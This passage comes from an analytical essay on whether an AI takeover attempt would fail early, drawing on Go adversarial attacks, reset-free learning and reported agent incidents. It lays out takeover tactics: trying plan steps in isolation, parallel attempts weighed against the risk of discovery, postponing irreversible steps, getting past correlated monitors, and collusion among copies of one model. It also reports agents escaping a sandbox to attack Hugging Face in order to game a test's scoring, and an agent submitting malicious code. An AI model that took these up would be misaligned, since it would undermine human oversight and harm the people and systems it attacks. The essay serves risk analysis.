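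An AI can also learn bad habits from free resets. Farrahi and Mahmood describe a simulated one-legged robot that should hop forward. They stopped ending the attempt when the robot fell, but still stood it up again. The robot could then earn the most reward by repeatedly diving forward and falling over, because diving is faster than hopping. They had to subtract 500 points per fall to make it hop. Outside the simulator, a robot with this habit would stay on the ground after its first dive.

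### Learning when nobody resets the world

An environment is *reversible* if an agent can always get back to any state it has left. An action is *irreversible* if no sequence of the agent's later actions can return it to the state it was in before. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that can open and close a door forever, but can also push an object out of its reach. By this definition, Go is full of irreversible actions, since a player can't take back a stone. The program learns Go easily because resetting the game undoes all of them.

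Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, tried to replace outside resets with a skill that the agent learns. Their agent has two policies, one for doing the task and one for returning to the start. Before each action, it estimates how well the return policy would do afterwards. If that estimate, Q, is below a threshold, the agent cancels the action and goes back:

take the action only if Q(return from state s after action a) > Q(min)

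In a small grid with traps, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut outside resets by 78 per cent without increasing the steps needed to solve the task. A simulated robot that pushes a puck learned more slowly than with ordinary training but reached the same reward with half the outside resets. A simulated cheetah that ran near a cliff needed about a tenth as many outside resets and ended with a higher reward, because it wasted less time at the bottom of the cliff.

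Learning to return to the starting state matters even when every action can be undone. In one task, an agent had to catch a ball in a cup. Without resets or a policy for returning to the start, it kept the ball in the cup once it had caught it, because that earned the maximum reward, so it never learned to catch the ball from below.

Sharma and colleagues built the EARL benchmark to measure how much worse agents perform without frequent resets. The agents got a reset only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps, roughly a thousandth as often as in ordinary training. Scores on the first three tasks below range from 0 to 1. The other tasks each use their own scale, where higher is better.

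| Task | Ordinary method, rare resets | Best result with rare resets | Ordinary method, frequent resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a mug | 0.32 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Close a door | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Insert a peg | 0.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Operate a kitchen | −2,705 | −2,639 | 1,204 |
| Pick up a light bulb | −239 | 729 | 2,029 |
| Walk to a target | −1,041 | −186 | −42 |

Ordinary methods therefore lost most or all of their performance on every task. Special methods recovered the lost performance on the two easiest tasks but made almost no progress on the peg and kitchen tasks.

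Later methods have narrowed the gap. Patil and colleagues' agent also alternates between doing the task and returning to the start, but it switches early when it is confident that it could reach its current goal, so it spends more time in situations it has not yet mastered. It matched or beat agents trained with frequent resets on the door and peg tasks. Yang, Moerland and Preuss (2024) report in *Reset-free Reinforcement Learning with World Models* that agents that learn a model of their environment outperform all earlier reset-free methods with less supervision. But none of Patil and colleagues' tasks has irreversible states, and they warn that their method could do badly where an agent can get permanently stuck.

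Training with rare resets also had an advantage. When Sharma and colleagues started the mug task from random positions instead of the usual ones, the agent trained with frequent resets lost 37.4 per cent of its performance, while two agents trained with rare resets lost 2 and 14.3 per cent. Those two had covered more of the table during training. Resets may therefore contribute to the fragility of game programs, since a program that always restarts from the same position encounters fewer unusual positions.

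### A plan with twenty steps

Suppose a plan has 20 necessary steps, each of which succeeds with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The plan succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. If the agent can retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which has probability 0.05² = 0.0025. The plan then succeeds with probability 0.9975²⁰, or about 95 per cent.

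In general, if e is the chance of an error at each of n steps and r is the chance of recovering from it,

chance that the plan succeeds = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

| Error rate per step | No recovery | Recovers from half of errors | One independent retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 36% | 82% |
| 5% | 36% | 60% | 95% |
| 1% | 82% | 90% | 99.8% |

An agent that errs on 10 per cent of steps but can retry does exactly as well as one that errs on 1 per cent and can't. The chance to recover can therefore matter more than the error rate, as the recovery factor u in DAgger's bound also implied. Go programs gained little from learning this kind of recovery, because damage from one game never carried over to the next.

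Language models that carry out tasks on computers recover from many of their errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that these agents corrected 659 of 1,202 errors (54.8 per cent) without outside help in OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks, and 66 of 201 (32.8 per cent) in web tasks. Recovery typically took two steps. The 20-step plan would succeed 63 per cent of the time with the desktop recovery rate and 50 per cent with the web rate, compared with 36 per cent without recovery. The calculation is only illustrative, because desktop tasks rarely involve an opponent and many of the errors were small.

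Retries also help less when the second attempt would fail for the same reason as the first. If half of all failures come from a mistaken belief that would spoil both attempts, the plan with retries succeeds only 59 per cent of the time. In *You Only Live Once*, Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) studied agents that had one attempt at a task in an unfamiliar situation. Standard algorithms often struggled to recover once they had left familiar states. A method that steered agents back towards states like those in their earlier experience made them 20 to 60 per cent more successful.

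Not every step allows a retry. If one of the 20 steps is irreversible and the other 19 allow a retry, the plan succeeds 91 per cent of the time. The success rate falls to 75 per cent with five irreversible steps and 58 per cent with ten. So a plan can contain a few irreversible steps and still be likely to succeed.

Even at the lowest of these figures, an AI with no chance to recover would succeed in a takeover 36 per cent of the time, which is still a disastrously high risk of losing control of the world.

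### Does a world-changing AI get only one attempt?

An AI attempting a takeover could test many parts of its plan separately before relying on them. It could try a method of persuasion on someone with no power to stop it, or a manufacturing process in one small workshop. If its influence grew gradually, each stage would also be a trial for the next. People who expect a takeover to fail early often say that the AI would get only one attempt, so it could not learn from mistakes as a game program does, but this treats the whole plan as a single action.

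Parallel copies could save time by making many attempts at once, but each failure would still risk exposing the AI. If a break-in succeeds 5 per cent of the time, 100 copies that each try a different target have a 99.4 per cent chance of at least one success. If 1 per cent of failed attempts lead investigators to the AI, those 100 attempts also carry a 62 per cent chance of discovery. An AI that made its attempts one at a time and stopped after the first success would get in undetected 84 per cent of the time.

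The AI could also practise in simulation, which is the nearest thing to self-play outside games. Developers already train language-model agents this way. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) uses one language model to generate the responses that real software would give, so that another can practise without access to the software. *GenEnv* (2025) cites an experiment in which agents that practised on simulated screens did about as well as agents trained on real ones.

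But an AI can learn the wrong lessons from simulated practice. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tests how accurately language models predict the result of an action, given the environment's state and the action's code. It attributes their failures to a basic conflict between the way language models generate text and the exact logic of software. It also cautions that success on its test would not show that a model can simulate an environment whose rules are implicit. The rules governing how a society would react to a takeover attempt are implicit.

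The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that a substantial gap remains between synthetic environments and real ones. Errors in the simulation can teach an agent strategies that work only there, and a narrow range of scenarios makes it more likely to memorise patterns. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) notes that simulated data often lacks real-world noise and rare events. In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026), an agent trained in simulation did not transfer effectively to the physical system it was meant to control.

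People are especially hard to simulate. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) lists ways simulated users can differ from real ones, including how much they reveal at a time, when they ask for clarification and how they react to the system's mistakes. Real users may get angry, accuse the system or change their approach. An AI that had practised deceiving simulated officials might therefore be least prepared for how real officials react once something goes wrong.

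Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, see this as an old problem from robotics and recommend solutions from that field, such as randomly varying the simulation so that an agent can't rely on its details. OpenAI Five's developers randomised parts of its training games for a similar reason. This helps only if reality falls within the range of the simulations.

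Copying a situation exactly would avoid these errors. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves an agent's memory together with the state of its environment, so that the agent can return to an earlier point and try again with what it learned from the failed attempt. This works because the developers control the environment. An AI could use the same method on its own computers, for example to practise against a copy of some software before attacking the original, but it couldn't restore a government to its state before a failed coup.

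A failed attempt may also warn the people it was aimed at. If their precautions reduce the chance that a retry succeeds from 95 to 50 per cent, the 20-step plan with retries succeeds 60 per cent of the time instead of 95. If the first failure leads them to shut the AI down, it cannot retry at all. Some situations also arise only once. An AI could not study earlier cases to predict how a country would first respond to losing control of its army, and the second response would come from people who remembered the first.

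The AI therefore gets only one attempt at some steps, but it can retry most of its preparation. How much the single-attempt limit helps the early-failure argument depends on when those steps come. An agent that followed the rule from *Leave no Trace* would avoid irreversible actions wherever it could, and an AI with a long plan would have the same reason to leave them until last. It would then face its worst odds after it had gathered a lot of power. The need for secrecy is the main obstacle to postponing the risk, because the discovery of a single crime in the first week could be irreversible.

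It is also hard to know which actions are irreversible. Eysenbach and colleagues' agent had no list of them. It learned to predict which states it could not return from, partly by entering some of them and waiting for an outside reset. An AI without outside resets would have to identify dangerous actions before taking them. It could learn about many from human history, but history would be a poor guide to actions that only an AI could take.

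### The attackers needed restarts too

The attackers that beat KataGo depended on free restarts at least as much as KataGo did. The ring attacker needed about a million games against a copy of KataGo that was no longer learning, and it could lose nearly all the early ones without consequence.

People resisting an AI in the world might have neither free restarts nor an opponent that forgets their earlier attempts. If they tried to shut the AI down and failed, they could lose access to its computers, and an AI that learned from the attempt would be harder to surprise the next time. The AI would face the same difficulty, since its own attempts would also be hard to repeat and people would remember them.

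OpenAI Five's public matches show how attackers do with much less practice. Berner and colleagues opened the matches to test whether creative or unusual play could consistently exploit the program. Over four days, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games, a little more than two per team, and 29 teams won a total of 42 games. People abandoned 3,140 of the games counted as their losses, so the program's record partly reflects teams that gave up. Without those games, the human teams still won only about 1 per cent. They could also lose and play again without lasting harm, which people resisting an AI in the world could not do.

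Human attackers don't always need a million attempts, because they can reason about what they see. Kellin Pelrine learned the ring attack from records of games the computer had already played. People resisting an AI outside a game could similarly learn from records of its earlier behaviour, or practise on a copy if they had one. Without either, they would have to find a flaw in very few attempts, and results from attackers with unlimited restarts are weak evidence that they could.

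The lack of free restarts therefore weakens both inferences. It weakens the robustness inference most for irreversible steps that nobody can rehearse realistically, and much less for preparation that an AI can repeat or simulate. It weakens the fragility inference where an AI would fail only if an opponent found a hidden flaw. Even if no opponent found one, an AI could still fail by misjudging an action it could not undo.

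## Whether opponents would be there to exploit an AI attempting takeover

The researchers who beat KataGo knew what they were playing against and could download a copy of it. They had months to look for a flaw, and KataGo had to answer every move they made. When it blundered, they won under the rules of Go. Anyone resisting an AI's attempt at takeover would first have to secure each of these advantages. The fragility inference assumes that opponents would have them wherever it relies on flaws that only an opponent would find.

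### What an opponent needs

To turn a flaw in an AI into a defeat, an opponent needs five things:

1. *Knowledge* that a conflict is under way, and with which system.
2. *Access* to the AI, or to a copy similar enough to share its flaws.
3. *Time* to find a flaw before the outcome is certain.
4. *A channel* for presenting the harmful input, such as a message, an image or a false price.
5. *Power* to act on the resulting error before the AI recovers from it.

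According to CSET's *Securing AI*, a 2022 brief from a research centre at Georgetown University, published attacks on AI systems tend to ignore practical obstacles such as gaining access, changes in lighting, noisy data transmission and redundant sensors. A pattern that fools a camera in a laboratory may fail against a drone that also carries radar.

Opponents may be able to stop an AI without exploiting a flaw in the model. *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay on the computer security blog Schneier on Security, warns that mathematical attacks on models make good academic papers, but that insecure software is the likelier way into most of these systems. People fighting an AI could steal its passwords, close its accounts or cut its power. Such measures would support the claim that takeover attempts fail early, but not the fragility inference, because they would work equally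 well against an AI with no blind spots.

Having many opponents helps less if they all depend on the same warning. Suppose each opponent has a 50% chance of learning about the conflict in time, and those that do each have a 10% chance of meeting the other four conditions. The chance that at least one defeats the AI depends on whether they find out separately or together.

| Opponents | Each finds out independently | All find out or none do |
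|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 50 | 92% | 50% |

In the last column, adding opponents can't raise the chance above 50 per cent, because half the time nobody knows there is anything to fight.

### Developers, states, users and rival AIs

The likely opponents differ in which conditions they can meet.

| Opponent | Knowledge | Access | Time | Channel | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
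| Developers | Have the records, but may misread them | Full, with copies | Plenty before release | Direct | Can retrain it or shut it down, unless it also runs elsewhere |
| States | Intelligence services | Need the developer's help, or must steal a copy | Slow to decide | Mostly indirect | Courts, police, armies |
| Ordinary users | See odd behaviour one conversation at a time | Conversation only | Little each, but there are many of them | Direct | Very little alone |
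| Rival AIs | Can watch constantly if someone assigns them to | Depends on their owners | Search quickly | Messages, trade, networks | Whatever people have given them |

Developers are in the best position to exploit an AI because they can attack a private copy as often as they like and return it to a saved state after each attempt, which other opponents would be unable to do. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, Adam Gleave's 2023 essay, proposes using this advantage during training. Developers would regularly restore the AI to an earlier version and retrain it under an improved overseer. The overseer would then only have to avoid falling for the same trick repeatedly.

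Developers may still fail to notice the conflict. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, considers an AI that developers penalise whenever they catch it misbehaving. The AI may learn to behave well, or it may learn which kinds of misbehaviour people catch and avoid only those. Christiano finds it unclear which it would learn. He also doubts that developers would see offences getting steadily worse, because a half-measure that people detect is a mistake from the AI's point of view.

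Training can even make the AI the better-prepared attacker. An AI trained to earn an overseer's approval practises against that overseer, as the ring attacker practised against KataGo. Gleave considers a check that developers run only once, at the end, much harder to fool, because the AI gets no practice against it. But few companies would abandon an expensive system after one failed check. They would probably adjust the training and test again, which would give the AI several attempts.

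A commenter on the essay thought this danger was overstated. The commenter argued that people keep correcting the overseer while the AI trains, so the overseer only has to be reliable for what the AI currently does, and its flaws mainly increase the amount of human feedback needed. Gleave partly agreed, but replied that the extra feedback needed could be enormous and that people cannot give it on work too complex for them to judge.

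States have far more power than developers but would usually need a developer's cooperation to get a copy of the AI. Users have neither a copy nor power, but they can exploit a flaw that somebody else has found. Kellin Pelrine needed only a few games of trial and error to adapt the ring attack to Leela Zero. One well-equipped opponent could therefore find a flaw and share it with thousands of others, provided the AI left them a way to communicate.

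The time a search takes depends on hardware. The ring attacker's 2,223 GPU-days would take more than seven months on 10 GPUs and just over two days on 1,000, if the work divided perfectly. If finding a flaw in a much larger AI also took about 10 per cent of the computing used to train it, and training had occupied a data centre for 90 days, the search would take nine days there. Nobody has shown that this percentage holds for much larger AIs. An AI that controlled the data centres could stop its opponents from running the search.

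### "Cannot be exploited" and "will not be exploited"

Gleave's essay counts robustness as solved "if systems cannot be practically exploited to cause catastrophic outcomes". This is a deliberately low bar. An AI would meet it even if attackers could always trick it into giving them 10 per cent more in a trade. It would also meet it if attackers could temporarily divert most of its resources, as long as the damage was not permanent and the attackers eventually ran out of tricks.

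Vojta Kovarik, an alignment researcher with a background in mathematics and game theory, pointed out in a comment that a system can meet the definition by ensuring that nobody tries to exploit it. For example, he wrote, an exploitable AI that takes over the world "is no longer exploitable". Kovarik thought that, for some people, how they distinguish "cannot be exploited" from "will not be exploited" nearly decides how much robustness research matters.

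The formula for exploitability can express this distinction. Let S be the set of strategies that the remaining opponents can actually carry out. The exploitability that matters in practice is then

v − min over σ in S of u(π, σ)

Removing strategies from S can lower practical exploitability but never raise it. If every opponent able to play paper disappeared, the practical exploitability of the rock-paper-scissors player who favours rock would fall from 0.25 to 0, even though the player would be as predictable as before. An AI that disarms its opponents also removes strategies from S.

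KataGo was in public use for years without trouble because opponents did not exploit its weaknesses, though they could have. Kovarik has suggested that if developers fixed one weakness in a Go program, another might never come to light, because few people have any reason to look. Tseng and colleagues did look, and found both larger rings and the gift attack. A long period without known exploits is therefore weak evidence about what a determined search would find.

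A takeover attempt that openly threatened a government would give thousands of skilled people a strong reason to search for the AI's weaknesses. In a longer comment, Kovarik described an economy that relies on AI systems with many security holes. Some holes go unused because nobody knows about them, and others because the people able to use them have better things to do. When the stakes suddenly rise, holes that were not worth anyone's time become worth exploiting.

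The fragility inference leaves out similar flaws in other systems, which would help the AI. Kovarik lists among the dangers an AI that is normally too weak to cause a catastrophe but succeeds because the systems around it are so easy to exploit. A bank's fraud detector or an army's image-recognition software may be as fragile as KataGo, and the AI might be better at finding their flaws than people are at finding the AI's.

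### Flaws as a weapon, and how long they would last

Another commenter under the essay described adversarial examples, inputs built to make an AI err, as a weapon people could use against AIs for good purposes. Solving robustness would let AIs protect themselves against it. The commenter's main example was an AI that has secretly broken into a server but still has to talk to people every day. Interrogators who knew how to exploit its flaws might get it to reveal the break-in. The commenter was less serious about confusing robot armies, but suggested that militaries should probably already be designing camouflage that also misleads image-recognition software. Ideally, in the commenter's view, developers would make their systems generally robust but leave a few secret weaknesses. Even so, the commenter guessed that solving robustness would do more good than harm.

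Gleave replied that this was a good point about an AI that acts in the world, although flaws in the helper systems that keep it in check are still undesirable. He added that developers might plant weaknesses that are cryptographically hard to find without knowing how to construct them. But he expected an AI's flaws to be useful against it only for a short time. If robustness is practically achievable, he argued, very capable systems will eventually improve themselves until they have it, so the period in which an AI is dangerous and deceptive but can't remove its own flaws might be quite brief. He thought the flaws could still give an early warning.

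His prediction depends on robustness being achievable, and the evidence on that was discouraging when he wrote. The essay reports that one of the best defences for image classifiers in 2022 kept 74 per cent accuracy on ordinary photographs but only 43 per cent after an attacker slightly altered them. Another defence, with a mathematical guarantee, reached 84 per cent on ordinary photographs, compared with 91 per cent for the best undefended model. The essay calls such losses a "robustness tax". CSET likewise found that patches for machine-learning systems often fix a vulnerability only partly, and that they can be expensive or reduce performance.

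Cryptography offers a more hopeful precedent for defenders, including an AI that defends itself. Codebreakers defeated new ciphers for many decades. They broke the Data Encryption Standard of 1975 in 1999, but its successor, adopted in 2001, has resisted intense study ever since. In his essay, Gleave grants that AI could follow the same path once advanced systems do some of the research, and he suggests measuring whether robustness improves with scale as quickly as capability does. If robustness improves more slowly, the flaws will outlast each advance in capability, and people will be able to exploit them for longer than Gleave's reply implies.

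An AI would be well placed to attack itself. If it had obtained its own parameters and enough computing power, it could run copies of itself against its own attackers and try again after each loss, even a million times. But in the nine rounds of attack and defence in Go, finding flaws took far more computing power than fixing them, and a self-repairing AI would have to supply enough for both. It would also have to make sure that each retrained version kept its goals, which is a problem its developers had evidently failed to solve.

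While developers control an AI's parameters, it cannot retrain itself without either being noticed or deceiving them. It might still work around a weakness it knows about, for instance by refusing the kind of conversation in which it gives things away, or by asking a second system to check its decisions. Its vulnerability would therefore probably end one flaw at a time. The flaws it does not know about would last longest, and people could preserve those by keeping them secret until they needed to use them.

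An exploit that opponents keep secret may no longer work if the AI has changed since they last tested it. KataGo's developers needed only a few months of retraining to defeat the original ring attacker. Opponents could test their exploit on the current version, but they would risk revealing it.

### Fast, hidden and gradual takeovers

In a fast takeover, opponents exist at the start but have no time to search for flaws in the AI. If the AI needs three days and finding a flaw takes nine, only flaws that people found beforehand can help. In a hidden takeover, opponents have time to search but don't know that a takeover is under way. After the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, online commenters described possible routes to takeover ranging from a sudden robot coup to one in which people willingly give AIs everything they need and the AIs later turn on them. On the second route, people might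 have daily access to the AI for years and never think to look for a way to defeat it.

Once the takeover is complete, Kovarik's remark applies, and opponents can no longer exploit the AI's flaws. The AI can still fail without an opponent, by misjudging an irreversible action or relying on a regularity that its own changes have destroyed. So if a takeover is fast or hidden, only the weaker form of the fragility inference holds, and KataGo is no longer the main evidence for it.

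A gradual takeover leaves more opponents in place, and many of them would be AIs. Christiano considers this the most likely setting for a catastrophe. In his account, AI systems already run warehouses, factories and data centres, write most code and make most trades before anything goes wrong. The world has become too complicated for people to follow closely, so they rely mostly on AIs to detect and correct bad behaviour by other AIs. He does not think this is bad in itself, and expects good outcomes to include good AIs that keep bad ones in check. In 2023 he thought that people would probably be all right even if every deep-learning system then in use turned on them at once, but that this would become less true over time.

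The most important factor in such a world is whether the AIs miss the same attempts. Suppose five monitors each miss an attempt 20 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss about one attempt in 3,000, but if they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all five miss one in five. Gleave recommends combining different kinds of checks for this reason, but warns that an attack on one system often works on others and that an AI could design a single input to fool several at once.

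Rival AIs that do notice may have aims of their own. They could exploit the AI's flaws to stop it, or they could bargain with it. An AI that knows a rival's weakness can gain more by threatening to exploit it than by doing so, particularly if the rival can retaliate. The essay compares the result to nuclear deterrence but describes it as less stable, because it is often hard to tell who launched a cyberattack and many more parties can launch one. AIs might instead agree to modify themselves so that they could not attack one another, although each would have to verify that the others had done so.

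People could make such bargains too. In August 2026 Kovarik published a research agenda on infrastructure for trading with partially misaligned AIs. A bargain might prevent a war, but it also removes an opponent. A rival that accepts a share of the proceeds for keeping quiet has a reason not to stop a takeover, even though it has the knowledge, access and time to do so.

The third possibility is collusion, in which the rivals join the attempt. It would be most natural between copies of one model, which may share goals as well as blind spots. For people trying to stop a takeover, collusion is worse than having no rival AIs, because the systems they rely on for warnings would give false ones.

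The fragility inference is therefore most likely to hold in a gradual takeover, provided the AIs are diverse and people can still act on what they learn. But a gradual takeover also gives the AI more time to repair itself and learn from failed attempts. Which effect is larger depends on which side learns faster, and we cannot determine that from results with frozen game programs.

### What agents in open settings have met

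Some AI agents have already dealt with people who had reasons to exploit or resist them. None of these cases was a takeover attempt, but they show which of the five conditions are easy to meet.

*Project Vend* describes how Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Claude chose stock, set prices and answered customers' messages. Customers talked it into handing out discount codes and giving some goods away. One customer questioned the staff discount, since nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees. Claude announced that it would end the discounts, but resumed them within days.

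The customers could communicate freely with the agent, had weeks to experiment and could take the goods. They found its weakness almost at once through ordinary persuasion, without a copy of the model or any automated search. Anthropic suspected that the agent's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to please. An AI attempting takeover might have lost that trait, but it would still have to deal with outsiders who wanted something from it.

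A second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, used newer models, better tools and another agent as manager, and the shop's finances improved greatly. One of the more useful changes was making the agent check prices and delivery times before it replied to a request. Staff could still talk it into bad decisions. It was ready to agree to a contract that fixed the price of onions in advance until an employee pointed out that American law bans onion futures. Also in December, The Wall Street Journal reported that its journalists had persuaded a version of the agent in their newsroom to cut all its prices to zero. Better models and procedures had reduced the losses without removing the weakness, much as retraining did for KataGo.

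The intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was far more serious. OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills in an environment it believed was isolated, but on 11–13 July 2026 the agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident. Its August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

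Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them, according to its August 2026 *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI had the best access of anyone, but it did not know it was involved until nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended. The sequence suggests that OpenAI identified its agents through ordinary investigation, and there is no sign that anyone defeated them by exploiting a blind spot like KataGo's. Some commentators argued that events had moved too fast for humans to respond and that Hugging Face could hope to keep up only by using its own AIs.

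The incident is also evidence about collusion, because agents that their developer meant to keep apart found a way to cooperate, and more than half of them took part in the attack. About 500 did not, but that doesn't mean they resisted it or raised an alarm. OpenAI could still act once it knew. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks.

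In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported a more reassuring case. An AI agent submitted malicious code to a software project, and the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, rejected it before it became part of the project. Such a review requires ordinary vigilance but no knowledge of the agent's weaknesses, and it would have stopped a human attacker too.

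Of these cases, only the shop resembles the attacks on KataGo, and the people exploiting it wanted cheap snacks and metal cubes. In the two cases where an agent did something harmful, the defenders relied on investigation and review. Such defences give the early-failure argument some independent support, at least for attempts that are clumsy or that pass through someone's routine checks. They would weaken if AIs took over the checking as well. An absence of opponents does little to support the robustness inference, because an AI that nobody exploits may succeed without being any better at handling the world it has changed.
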